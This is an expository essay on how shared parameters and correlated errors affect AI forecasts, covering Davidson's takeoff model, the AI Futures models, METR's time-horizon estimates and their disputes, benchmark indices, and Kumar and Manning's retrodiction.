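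### How the date and the length of takeoff move together

The training requirement affects both the date of full automation and the length of takeoff. When Davidson replaced his distribution for this requirement with a lower one, with a median of 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to about 2034 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) personally put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at 25%, and said it would be 40% with the lower requirement.

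Uncertainty about the training requirement makes early automation dates go with short takeoffs. Uncertainty about the gap between the requirements for moderately capable AI and full automation has the opposite effect. If the requirement for full automation is fixed, a wider gap means that moderately capable AI arrives sooner and has longer to speed up research, so full automation comes earlier, after a longer takeoff. The correlation between the date and the length of takeoff therefore depends on which parameter the forecaster is less sure about, and it can't be inferred from the marginal intervals for the two outputs.

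Combining medians from one simulation can also be misleading. Davidson reports that two years before full automation, the median doubling time is 1.2 years for hardware efficiency, 1.2 years for software efficiency and 2.4 years for world output. He calculated each median separately, so these figures may not come from the same simulated world.

### Objections and replies

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected that Davidson measured each parameter's importance by varying it while holding the others at their best guesses, which makes the result depend on those guesses. For example, the width of the gap can matter a great deal if full automation is hard to achieve, but the gap can't be wide if full automation is easy. The reviewer suggested averaging each parameter's effect over the possible values of the others, and measuring its correlation with the results across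 all simulations. Davidson's published summary still ranks parameters by varying them one at a time.

The same reviewer thought that new methods might advance AI in jumps that a smooth model can't represent. Davidson replied in part by adjusting his conclusions outside the model. He gave a large jump around the human range a probability of about 6% and added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year. He also expected takeoff to last about 30% longer in general, because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI and reassigning workers. These adjustments are judgements about the model's output as a whole, so they don't show how a jump would change the other quantities in the same world.

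The reviewer also wanted the model to let developers make up for a smaller training run by using more computing time when the AI runs. Davidson found that adding this option brought his best-guess date forward by about five years.

Later evidence moved the dates further. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reports that AI inputs had been growing five times faster than the model assumed, and that the updated model gives full automation by about 2030 instead of 2040. Correcting the input growth rate changes the date of every milestone because they all depend on it.

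### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also forecasts a sequence of milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) builds on earlier work, including Bio Anchors, Davidson's model and GATE. Davidson's model and GATE both used Bio Anchors' method for estimating the training requirement. If they agree on a date, part of the agreement may come from this shared method, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as independent evidence. The same applies to *AI 2027* and Kumar and Manning's counts, which both rely on Dean's compute forecast.

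The milestones in the AI Futures Model include an Automated Coder, a Superhuman AI Researcher and, later, superintelligence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes two phases in its note on a simpler alternative, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). First, AI automates coding, which speeds up AI research. Then superhuman "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, speeds it up further.

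In a model like this, uncertainty about earlier milestones carries over to later ones even if nobody imposes a correlation between their dates. Suppose, as an invented example, that the central forecasts are three years for the Automated Coder and four for the Superhuman AI Researcher, and that both dates depend on one unknown rate of progress, uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way. The intervals are then 2 to 4.5 years and 2.7 to 6 years. The coder always comes first, and if it arrives after two years instead of three, the researcher follows eight months later instead of twelve. Drawing the two dates independently from those intervals would put the researcher before the coder in about 20% of cases.

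A parameter that barely affects the date of the first milestone can greatly affect the date of the last. In the AI Futures Model, time horizons can grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and milestones are 5 and 15 doublings away.

| Reduction in each successive doubling time | 5 doublings | 15 doublings |
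|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 60 months |
| 5% | 18 months | 43 months |
| 10% | 16 months | 32 months |

At 10%, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so the formula must eventually become unrealistic. A forecaster who checks only whether the first milestone arrives on time would learn little about this parameter.

METR's simpler model deliberately leaves out such acceleration and assumes that compute efficiency rises fivefold a year. It also assumes that AI approaches but never reaches full automation of AI research. METR calls these assumptions conservative. They delay all milestones together, so the consistency of the model's forecasts across milestones is not evidence that 2032 is right.

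*Pseudocode for the model*, an undated draft of a takeoff model, mixes shared and separate draws. It creates 10,000 possible experiments and draws each one's duration and expected benefit from log-normal distributions, but uses a single value for how efficiently people monitor experiments. Separate draws are necessary because a research team with better taste looks at more candidate experiments and picks the best, which would gain nothing if all the experiments were identical. If the benefit has a σ of 0.5, the best of four experiments is typically about 1.65 times as good as the median experiment. To include uncertainty about how useful experiments are in general, the program would also have to draw the median benefit once per simulated world.

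### Algorithmic progress as a shared parameter

Every forecast of effective compute depends on a rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate differ widely. Davidson cites one estimate that efficiency in image recognition doubles every 16 months (about 1.7-fold a year) and another that it doubles every 10 months (about 2.3-fold a year). He assumed a doubling every 2.5 years in his own model, and estimated that assuming faster progress would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

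More recent estimates for language models start at about threefold a year. Estimates of catch-up progress, which measure how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier leading model falls, run from 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows what these rates imply if physical training compute also grows fivefold a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Algorithmic gain after three years | Growth in effective compute after three years | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
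|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Davidson) | 2.3 | 290 | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | 27 | 3,400 | 3.4 years |
| 5-fold | 125 | 16,000 | 2.9 years |
| 16-fold | 4,100 | 510,000 | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 216,000 | 27 million | 1.6 years |

Raising the annual gain from 3-fold to 60-fold makes the three-year gain 8,000 times larger but only cuts the time to cross Davidson's gap by about half. A forecast of dates can therefore look fairly robust even though the effective compute behind it is almost unknown.

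The two estimates measure different things, so 3-fold to 60-fold is not a sensible 90% interval for a single rate. Using it would make the algorithmic gain after three years uncertain by a factor of about 90 either way if the rate were constant, or 13 if it were redrawn each year. The catch-up rate applies to forecasts of when a smaller developer will match today's best model. It is probably too high for forecasting the best model itself, because a follower can learn from the leader's published methods or train on the leader's outputs, while the leader has nobody to copy.

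A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's leading model through better algorithms alone in about two years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, ten months if it grows 16-fold a year and seven months if it grows 60-fold. Compute thresholds become less informative about capabilities at the same rate. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could reproduce a 10^26 FLOP model in three years with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That model would fall below the European threshold, and Kumar and Manning's counts wouldn't include it.

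### Separating compute from algorithms

Historical estimates of how much compute and algorithms each contributed tend to have opposite errors. A simple way to estimate both is to fit

performance = constant + a × ln(compute) + b × year

In this model, a is the gain from compute and b is the gain from everything else that improved over time, which the analyst attributes to algorithms. Yearly algorithmic progress is e^(b/a). Newer models usually have both better algorithms and more compute, so it is hard to tell from the data which caused an improvement. A fit that overestimates a therefore tends to underestimate b. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the correlation between the errors in a and b is the negative of the correlation between ln(compute) and year, so if ln(compute) and year have a correlation of 0.8, the errors have a correlation of −0.8.

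For example, suppose that a is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 15% and b is 0.11 with a standard deviation of 25%. Algorithmic progress is then about threefold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6. Ignoring the correlation would give 1.8 to 5.1, which is too narrow.

For future performance, drawing a and b separately instead overstates the uncertainty. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the yearly improvement is uncertain by only 6% (one standard deviation), because the errors in a and b largely cancel, whereas separate draws would give 14%. If compute stopped growing, the forecast would depend on b alone and be uncertain by 25%. The split between compute and algorithms thus matters most when a forecaster expects their future mix to differ from the past.

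The negative correlation is between the estimates of past contributions. Future changes in the two growth rates may well be positively correlated, because developers need compute for the experiments that improve algorithms, and a fall in investment would slow both. A simulation can include both effects by drawing a and b together from the fit, then drawing a change in investment that affects compute and algorithms in the same direction.

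Using effective compute also means assuming that an algorithmic improvement multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. The reviewer of Davidson's report disputed this with published scaling laws for two types of language model, LSTMs and the newer transformers. Reducible loss scales with compute to the power of −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers, and the curves cross at 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP. According to the reviewer, the advantage of transformers therefore grows with compute to the power of 0.18. By these figures, switching to transformers is worth about 10 times the compute at 10^24 FLOP and 33 times at 10^27. A forecaster who measured the advantage at the smaller scale and reused it at the larger one would underestimate effective compute at the larger scale by a factor of about 3.5.

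## Capability trends measured on one set of tasks

Forecasters can extrapolate ability directly and avoid the uncertainty of inferring it from compute. Many use METR's time horizons for this. METR tests all AI models on the same tasks, so any fault in the tasks can affect many estimates at once.

### From task results to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. The current version has 228 tasks, mostly in software:

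1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate if METR has no usable times.
2. Each AI model attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve of success against task length for each model and reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time.
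4. METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. The line's slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 is logistic:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At the average β on METR's original tasks, each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon then has a 35% chance of success on a two-hour task, 65% on a half-hour task and 80% on a 12-minute task, so its 80% time horizon is 12 minutes. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues, who found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

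Sometimes β is itself a shared parameter. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), some benchmarks had only an overall score for each model, so METR assumed the average β for all of them. Suppose all tasks in such a benchmark are equally long, and two models released two years apart score 10% and 90%. With the average β, their horizons are 7.3 doublings apart and the doubling time is 100 days. If each doubling of task length actually multiplies the odds of failure by 2.2, the doubling time is 133 days. An error in β doesn't cancel here because it moves the two models' horizons in opposite directions.

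METR calculates its intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It samples task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curves. A family is a group of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, on which a model tends to do similarly well. Kwa and colleagues repeated the procedure 10,000 times.

Resampling only the attempts would make the intervals much too narrow. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Further attempts at the same task therefore add little information, and METR needs more tasks to measure horizons more precisely.

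### Resampling tasks for all models together

METR has described the bootstrap in two ways. Kwa and colleagues write that errors are highly correlated between models, because a sample with many easy tasks raises every model's estimate. They are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says the bootstrap runs independently for each model. This could mean that each model gets its own random sample of tasks, or only that the program fits each model's curve separately to the same sample.

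The interval for a single model is the same either way, but the interval for the doubling time isn't. Suppose an early model has a horizon of 4 minutes, and a model released 780 days later has one of 256 minutes. That is six doublings, or one every 130 days. If each horizon has a 95% interval of a factor of 2 either way, the doubling time depends on the correlation between the two errors:

| Correlation | 95% interval for the doubling time |
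|---|---|
| 0 | 105–170 days |
| 0.5 | 111–156 days |
| 0.9 | 121–141 days |
| 1 | exactly 130 days |

With more than two models, it also matters which models' errors are correlated. As with the estimates of chip capacity, an error common to all models doesn't change the growth rate, but an error in only the recent models does.

METR's published 95% interval for the doubling time suggests that its program applies each random set of tasks to all models, and that errors are correlated mainly between models of similar ability. If the errors for eleven leading models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, were about as large as METR's intervals imply but unrelated, the interval would be roughly 114 to 154 days. METR published a wider one, 107 to 161 days. This calculation is rough, but METR's code is public, so a forecaster who needs the joint distribution can rerun the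 bootstrap with the same tasks for every model.

There is better evidence from January 2026, when METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the horizons again:

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.1 |
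| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.1 |

When METR changed its tasks and testing software, its estimates for early models fell and those for recent models rose, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. If the old tasks had been too easy or too hard for all models, the estimates would have moved in the same direction. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between attempts, and only a small part to the new software. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't tested the models from before 2023 on the new tasks.

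In another note from January 2026, METR says its intervals have usually extended a factor of about two either way, and further for the newest models. It says comparisons between models are "a bit" more certain because the models' performance is correlated. By the formula for ratios, a comparison is more certain than a single horizon only if ρ is above 0.5. A ρ of 0.6 would narrow the factor from 2 to about 1.86. METR still thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

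### Errors in all models and errors in a few

The note from March 2026 estimates how much METR's modelling choices matter. Most alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models. METR still considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, and finds that reasonable alternatives generally stay within the published intervals. They affect different groups of models:

| Source of error | Models affected | Size |
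|---|---|---|
| Whose working time METR measures | All | Contractors took 5–18 times as long as maintainers on a few software issues |
| Tasks tidier than real work | All, with similar trends | Unknown |
| Which tasks the suite contains | Models of similar ability together | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Random errors in task lengths | Most capable models | About −30%, possibly 0 to −60% |
| Shape of the success curve | Mostly recent models | Up to −35% |
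| Publicly available tasks | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | −40% without them, usually 5–10% for other models |
| Luck and testing software | One model at a time | Usually small |

Only the errors in the top two rows change every horizon by roughly the same factor. If METR had timed maintainers who already knew the code, and they had been ten times faster on every task, every horizon would be ten times shorter but the doubling time would be the same.

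When METR left out the public tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a small set of eight-hour research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic, which makes both models, told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a time horizon.

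The shape of the curve matters most for the best models. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so their curves depend heavily on short tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, its 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

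An assumption shared by all models can still cause different errors for each. Until March 2026, METR's program mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so it exaggerated the growth between them. Correcting the mistake reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

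METR also tried using one β for all models, which predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than any alternative it tested. A single β is less noisy because every model's results contribute to it, but an error in it again pushes the estimates for strong and weak models in opposite directions.

The possible corrections overlap, so applying them one after another would overstate the total reduction. With the usual curve, correcting for random errors in task lengths lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Applying the 35% reduction for a different curve on top of this would give about 5 hours. But when METR made both changes together on the full set of tasks, it got results between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

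### Errors in level and errors in slope

A forecaster who assumes a constant doubling time, D, can calculate when AI will reach a target horizon:

time to target = D × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

If all horizons are too high by a factor k, the correct date is D × log₂(k) later, where D is the doubling time, however distant the target is. A tenfold error therefore delays the date by 3.3 doubling times. An error in D matters more for distant targets because it applies to every doubling. The table starts from the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and uses METR's doubling times since 2024, 2023 and 2019.

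| | D = 89 days | D = 131 days | D = 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to one working month, 167 hours (3.8 doublings) | 340 days | 500 days | 740 days |
| Time to one working year, 2,000 hours (7.4 doublings) | 660 days | 970 days | 1,450 days |
| Delay if all horizons are ten times too high | 295 days | 435 days | 650 days |

Choosing between the fastest and slowest trends moves the forecast date for a horizon of one working month by about 400 days, comparable to the effect of a tenfold error in every horizon. For a horizon of one working year, the choice moves the date by about 790 days, more than the tenfold error does at any of the three doubling times.

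An error in only the latest models' horizons changes the estimates of both the current horizon and its growth rate. The measured horizon doubled every 138 days between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours). At that rate, it would reach 167 hours about 520 days after Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is 35% lower and GPT-4's is correct, the horizon has further to grow and has been doubling more slowly, every 150 days. It would then reach 167 hours about 140 days later than first estimated. If both true horizons are 35% lower, the delay is only about 86 days.

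In its January note, METR says the most important results are the slope and the date when AI reaches a horizon of one month. The lengths of its tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, which makes the long-run slope less sensitive to errors in those lengths. If METR overstated lengths by a factor that grew steadily with task length and reached two for the longest tasks, the true doubling time would be about 8% longer.

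Errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks affect recent growth rates more than longer-run ones. METR has timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other lengths are estimates. Suppose the estimates for long tasks are twice the true lengths, so that Opus 4.6's horizon is 6 hours, while earlier models' horizons are correct. The doubling time since GPT-4 would rise from 138 to 158 days, but the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a horizon of about an hour, would rise from 97 to 134 days. Much of the apparent acceleration in 2025 could therefore come from one error in estimating long tasks.

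*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) also found the slope to be more robust than individual models' horizons. Gulyas replaced the logistic curve with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success doesn't rise as tasks get longer. Across 18 models, the doubling time was 130 days instead of 121, but GPT-5's horizon was 1.8 hours, half of METR's January estimate.

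Kwa and colleagues' original forecast of when AI would reach a one-month horizon had an 80% interval about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. The interval left out future changes in the trend and the possibility that the tasks don't represent real work, which they thought accounted for most of their uncertainty. Forecasts that reuse METR's trend can leave out more. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), for example, resamples the models but not METR's tasks.

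The trend is also becoming harder to extend. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR added this warning on 8 May 2026, when it also added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October 2026, describe that model as the last point on the plot.

### Converting human time into difficulty for AI

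METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the simpler of their two models,

ln(odds of success) = ability of the AI − β × f(log of human time)

The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty, and is the same for all AI models. METR's method treats f as a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allowed it to curve, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI, so raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

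The new estimates predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's approach on all twelve measures used. The estimates changed most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new and old curves were almost the same.

They also found that METR's horizons closely match their estimates of ability after a simple rescaling. METR's plot may therefore track the growth of AI ability well, even where it is a poor measure of how long a task AI can do. This is a problem for forecasters who treat a specific horizon, such as a month of work, as the point when AI can do a certain job.

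METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the shape of f beyond that point is unknown, and this affects forecasts for every future model. If ability keeps growing at the pace that has doubled horizons every 131 days, the time AI takes to go from 30 to 300 hours depends on how fast difficulty rises with human time over that range. It would take about 220 days if difficulty rises half as fast as it does below 30 hours, and about 870 days if it rises twice as fast.

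### The dispute over trajectories and 80% horizons

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's data with a Bayesian model based on item response theory. METR first estimates each horizon and then fits a trend, but Moss estimated task difficulty and the growth of ability in one step. Moss's model allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

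Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line (which means that horizons grow exponentially), an accelerating quadratic curve, a power law, and a curve that levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well but produced very different forecasts. The table gives the mean dates for a 50% horizon, with 95% intervals. The curve that levels off almost never reached either target.

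| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |

The choice between a straight line and a quadratic moves the one-month date by 10 months and the 125-year date by 31 months. The milestones are 46 months apart with the straight line and 25 months apart with the quadratic. A simulation that drew the shape separately for each milestone could put them as little as 15 or as much as 56 months apart, gaps that neither shape implies.

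A METR researcher replied under Moss's post that METR has data back to 2019, and that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period well. Moss then added the older data and again found little difference in fit, although no smooth curve fit a visible kink in the trend well. METR also reports that exponential growth fit its data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth in the horizon itself, but this doesn't rule out mild acceleration. Some forecasts depend heavily on acceleration. According to METR, changing one acceleration parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

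Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The argument depends on how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose 15-minute tasks come in three equally common kinds, and an AI succeeds at 99% of the easy ones, 80% of the average ones and 10% of the hard ones. Its success rate on a randomly chosen 15-minute task is then only 63%. The 80% horizon for random tasks, which Moss calls "marginal", is therefore shorter than the "typical" one for tasks of average difficulty. At 50%, the easy and hard tasks offset each other in Moss's model, so the two horizons are equal.

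For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes. The typical horizon is 26 times the marginal one, a difference of 4.7 doublings. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, using the marginal horizon should delay an 80% horizon of one month by about 20 months, which matches the gap between Moss's dates for the straight line. With the quadratic, the delay is 11 months because later doublings take less time. Moss's summary puts the effect at no more than about a year, which is too low for the straight line.

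METR disputes the tenfold error. It fits each curve to the results of all tasks, including the unusually hard ones, so the researcher considered METR's 80% horizons closer to marginal than to typical. Moss accepted that calling them typical was wrong, but doubted that they were marginal. For the newest model in the comparison, the researcher put Moss's typical horizon at around 110 minutes, METR's horizon at 42 minutes and Moss's marginal horizon at 5 minutes.

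A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal definition is correct, but the statistician's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. A likely reason for the disagreement is that Moss treated estimated task lengths like lengths measured by timing humans. If an estimate is wrong, the task looks unusually easy or hard for its length, and Moss's model counts the error as a real difference in difficulty.

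Moss acknowledges a related weakness. The analysis treats human times as known, so its intervals are too narrow. METR's March analysis suggests that errors in these times are large. About 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Correcting for this noise would probably raise METR's 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

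Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. But the evidence doesn't support a tenfold correction of METR's 80% horizons, because METR's own analyses point in the opposite direction and Moss's result depends on treating noisy task lengths as exact.

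### Indices that combine many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses item response theory, but it combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Nguyen and Fithian note that it doesn't convert ability into an outside unit, such as the time humans take to complete a task. The index can therefore include benchmarks for which no humans were timed, but its numbers are harder to interpret.

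The level of an index of this kind is arbitrary, so it can't be meaningfully wrong. Adding ten points to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty would not change any predicted score. The index's growth rate can still be wrong, because old and new models are often tested on different benchmarks and have to be linked through models tested on both.

Suppose model A was tested only on an old benchmark, model C only on a new one, and model B on both. The index estimates the new benchmark's difficulty from B's results. If B did better on the new benchmark than its general ability would justify, by the equivalent of five points, the index treats that benchmark as five points too easy. It then rates C and every later model tested only on the new benchmark five points too low. Adding more such models wouldn't reduce the error, which would shrink only with more models tested on both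 benchmarks or more benchmarks that connect the two groups.

A forecaster should take all the abilities and difficulties from one joint fit, as with the parameters of a scaling law. Drawing each model's ability from its own interval would ignore the error that the later models share and make the growth rate look too certain.

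## Testing and updating forecasts that share a parameter

If a forecaster's 90% intervals are well calibrated, nine in ten will contain the true value on average, however the outputs are related. But the dependence between outputs affects how often misses occur together. Suppose the forecaster gives a 90% interval for each of the ten data centres. If their utilisations are unrelated, there is a 35% chance that all ten intervals contain the true value and a 0.2% chance that five or more miss it. If ρ is 0.5, these chances are 51% and 4%. If all ten data centres have the same utilisation, there is a 90% chance that every interval contains the true value and a 10% chance that every interval misses it.

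Many correct intervals can be weak evidence that a forecaster is well calibrated if the outcomes share an unknown parameter. Suppose a sceptic thinks that a forecaster's "90%" intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time. If twelve outcomes are independent, twelve correct intervals are about 130 times as likely if the forecaster is right as if the sceptic is (0.9¹² ÷ 0.6¹²). If all twelve outcomes depend on one unknown, so that the intervals are all right or all wrong together, the ratio is only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6).

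### Kumar and Manning's retrodiction

Kumar and Manning tested their forecast of AI model counts by retrodiction, running the simulation for past years and comparing the results with the actual counts. The table gives the actual number of models above each threshold, with the simulation's 90% interval in brackets.

| Threshold | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2 (0–4) | 9 (8–27) | 29 (19–60) | 54 (36–128) |
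| 10^24 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–3) | 8 (3–10) | 19 (13–44) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 4 (0–5) |

All 12 counts are inside their intervals, which Kumar and Manning consider good evidence for the forecast to 2028. Twelve independent tests of correct 90% intervals would all succeed 28% of the time. But these tests are not independent, since every model above 10^25 FLOP is also counted above 10^24 and 10^23. Some were also very easy, including four where the interval runs from zero to zero because even the largest model of the time was below the threshold.

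A more serious problem is that Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data from 2017 to 2023, which include all four test years, and used the same data to choose the ranges for k and for the largest model's share of compute. In four of the eight cells that aren't trivially zero, the simulation's median equals the actual count. They also tested a slightly different simulation from the one they used for the forecast. For past years they drew the largest model's share evenly between 5% and 50%, while for future years they made small shares more likely.

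Kumar and Manning also counted the models close in size to the largest one, and these results show the dependence directly. Each cell gives the actual count, followed by the simulation's median.

| Distance from the largest model | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3.2 | 3, median 6 | 4, median 4 | 5, median 5 | 5, median 4 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 7, median 12 | 19, median 9 | 16, median 9 | 11, median 9 |
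| Within a factor of 32 | 11, median 18 | 27, median 15 | 22, median 15 | 17, median 14 |

All 12 of these counts are inside their intervals too, but all three counts for 2020 are below the median and none of the later ones are. The largest model's share, s, explains much of this pattern. With s at 46% in 2020 and 15% in 2022, the earlier formula of 2.3 ÷ s gives 5 and 15 models within a factor of ten, close to the actual 7 and 16. Because a year's three counts all depend on s, they are closer to one test than to three independent tests.

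If all 24 cells were independent, correct intervals would contain every count only 8% of the time, so a reader might suspect that the intervals were too wide. If the cells amount to four tests, one for each year, that probability rises to 66%. In that case, 24 successes favour the forecaster over the sceptic by a factor of about 5, and by less after allowing for the fitting.

A forecaster who has stored the simulated worlds can calculate the right benchmark instead of guessing the number of independent tests. The program treats each world as reality in turn and counts how many of the published intervals contain that world's values. The share of worlds in which all 12 intervals do so replaces the 28%. This benchmark accounts for shared inputs, overlapping counts and easy zeros, but not for fitting and testing on the same years. To avoid that problem, Kumar and Manning could have fitted the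 model to data up to 2020 and tested it on the next three years. They estimated that there would be 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and there were 24. This is closer to a fair test because they left 2024 out of the fit, but they did set the size of that year's largest model to its known value.

### Learning about one unit from another

Sharing a parameter weakens a test, but it also lets a forecaster learn more from each observation. Suppose the forecaster uses the hierarchical model and learns the exact value of unit 1. The surprise, d, is the difference between its logarithm and that of the forecaster's median:

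d = ln x₁ − μ = c + e₁

The forecaster knows this sum but not how much of it is the common error, c, and how much is the unit's own, e₁. If both errors follow bell curves, the expected split follows in three steps:

1. The covariance between c − ρd and d is Var(c) − ρ × (Var(c) + Var(e)). This is zero, because ρ equals Var(c) ÷ (Var(c) + Var(e)).
2. For bell curves, zero covariance means that the two quantities are independent. Learning d therefore leaves the mean of c − ρd at zero, so the expected value of c becomes ρd.
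3. Unit 2's own error is unrelated to d and still averages zero. The expected logarithm of unit 2 is therefore

E[ln x₂ | d] = μ + ρd

The expected logarithm of every other unit moves by ρ times the surprise, which is the rule used earlier to choose ρ. The remaining variance is (1 − ρ²) times the original.

For example, suppose one of the ten data centres has a utilisation of 28% instead of the expected 35%. The logarithm of its utilisation differs from the expected value by ln(28 ÷ 35), or −0.223. With ρ at 0.5, the expected logarithm for every other site falls by half as much, 0.112. The median utilisation for each of those sites falls to 31.3%, and the 90% interval becomes 22% to 44%.

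| Assumption | Median for each other site | Mean total for all ten (H100s at full rated speed) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 35% | 361,000 |
| Independent draws | 35% | 353,000 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 31% | 316,000 |
| Fully shared draw | 28% | 280,000 |

With independent draws, the total falls only because the forecaster now knows the output of one site. The other nine estimates can't move. If the forecaster went on to observe eight more sites, all at 28%, the estimate for the tenth would still be 35%, which hardly anyone would believe. In the hierarchical model, the estimate for an unobserved site moves by the average surprise at m observed sites times

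mρ ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With nine sites and ρ at 0.5, this is 0.9, and the estimate for the tenth site falls to 28.6%.

A simulation can do the update without a formula. The forecaster keeps only the simulated worlds in which site A's utilisation is close to 28%, and reads the other sites' utilisations from those worlds. If the program drew the sites independently, the other sites' utilisations have the same distribution in the kept worlds as in the rest, so the forecaster can't learn about them from site A. After Amazon disclosed a total, Epoch AI lowered its Trainium2 estimates for every period, in effect treating the errors in them as shared.

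When the observation itself is uncertain, the estimates should move less. The multiplier is then

Var(c) ÷ (Var(c) + Var(e) + variance of the measurement error)

In January 2026, when the best measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous best model. Steady growth towards 24 hours would have given about 7 hours by then. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered the January forecast much too conservative, but METR's estimate was very noisy, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that included 7.

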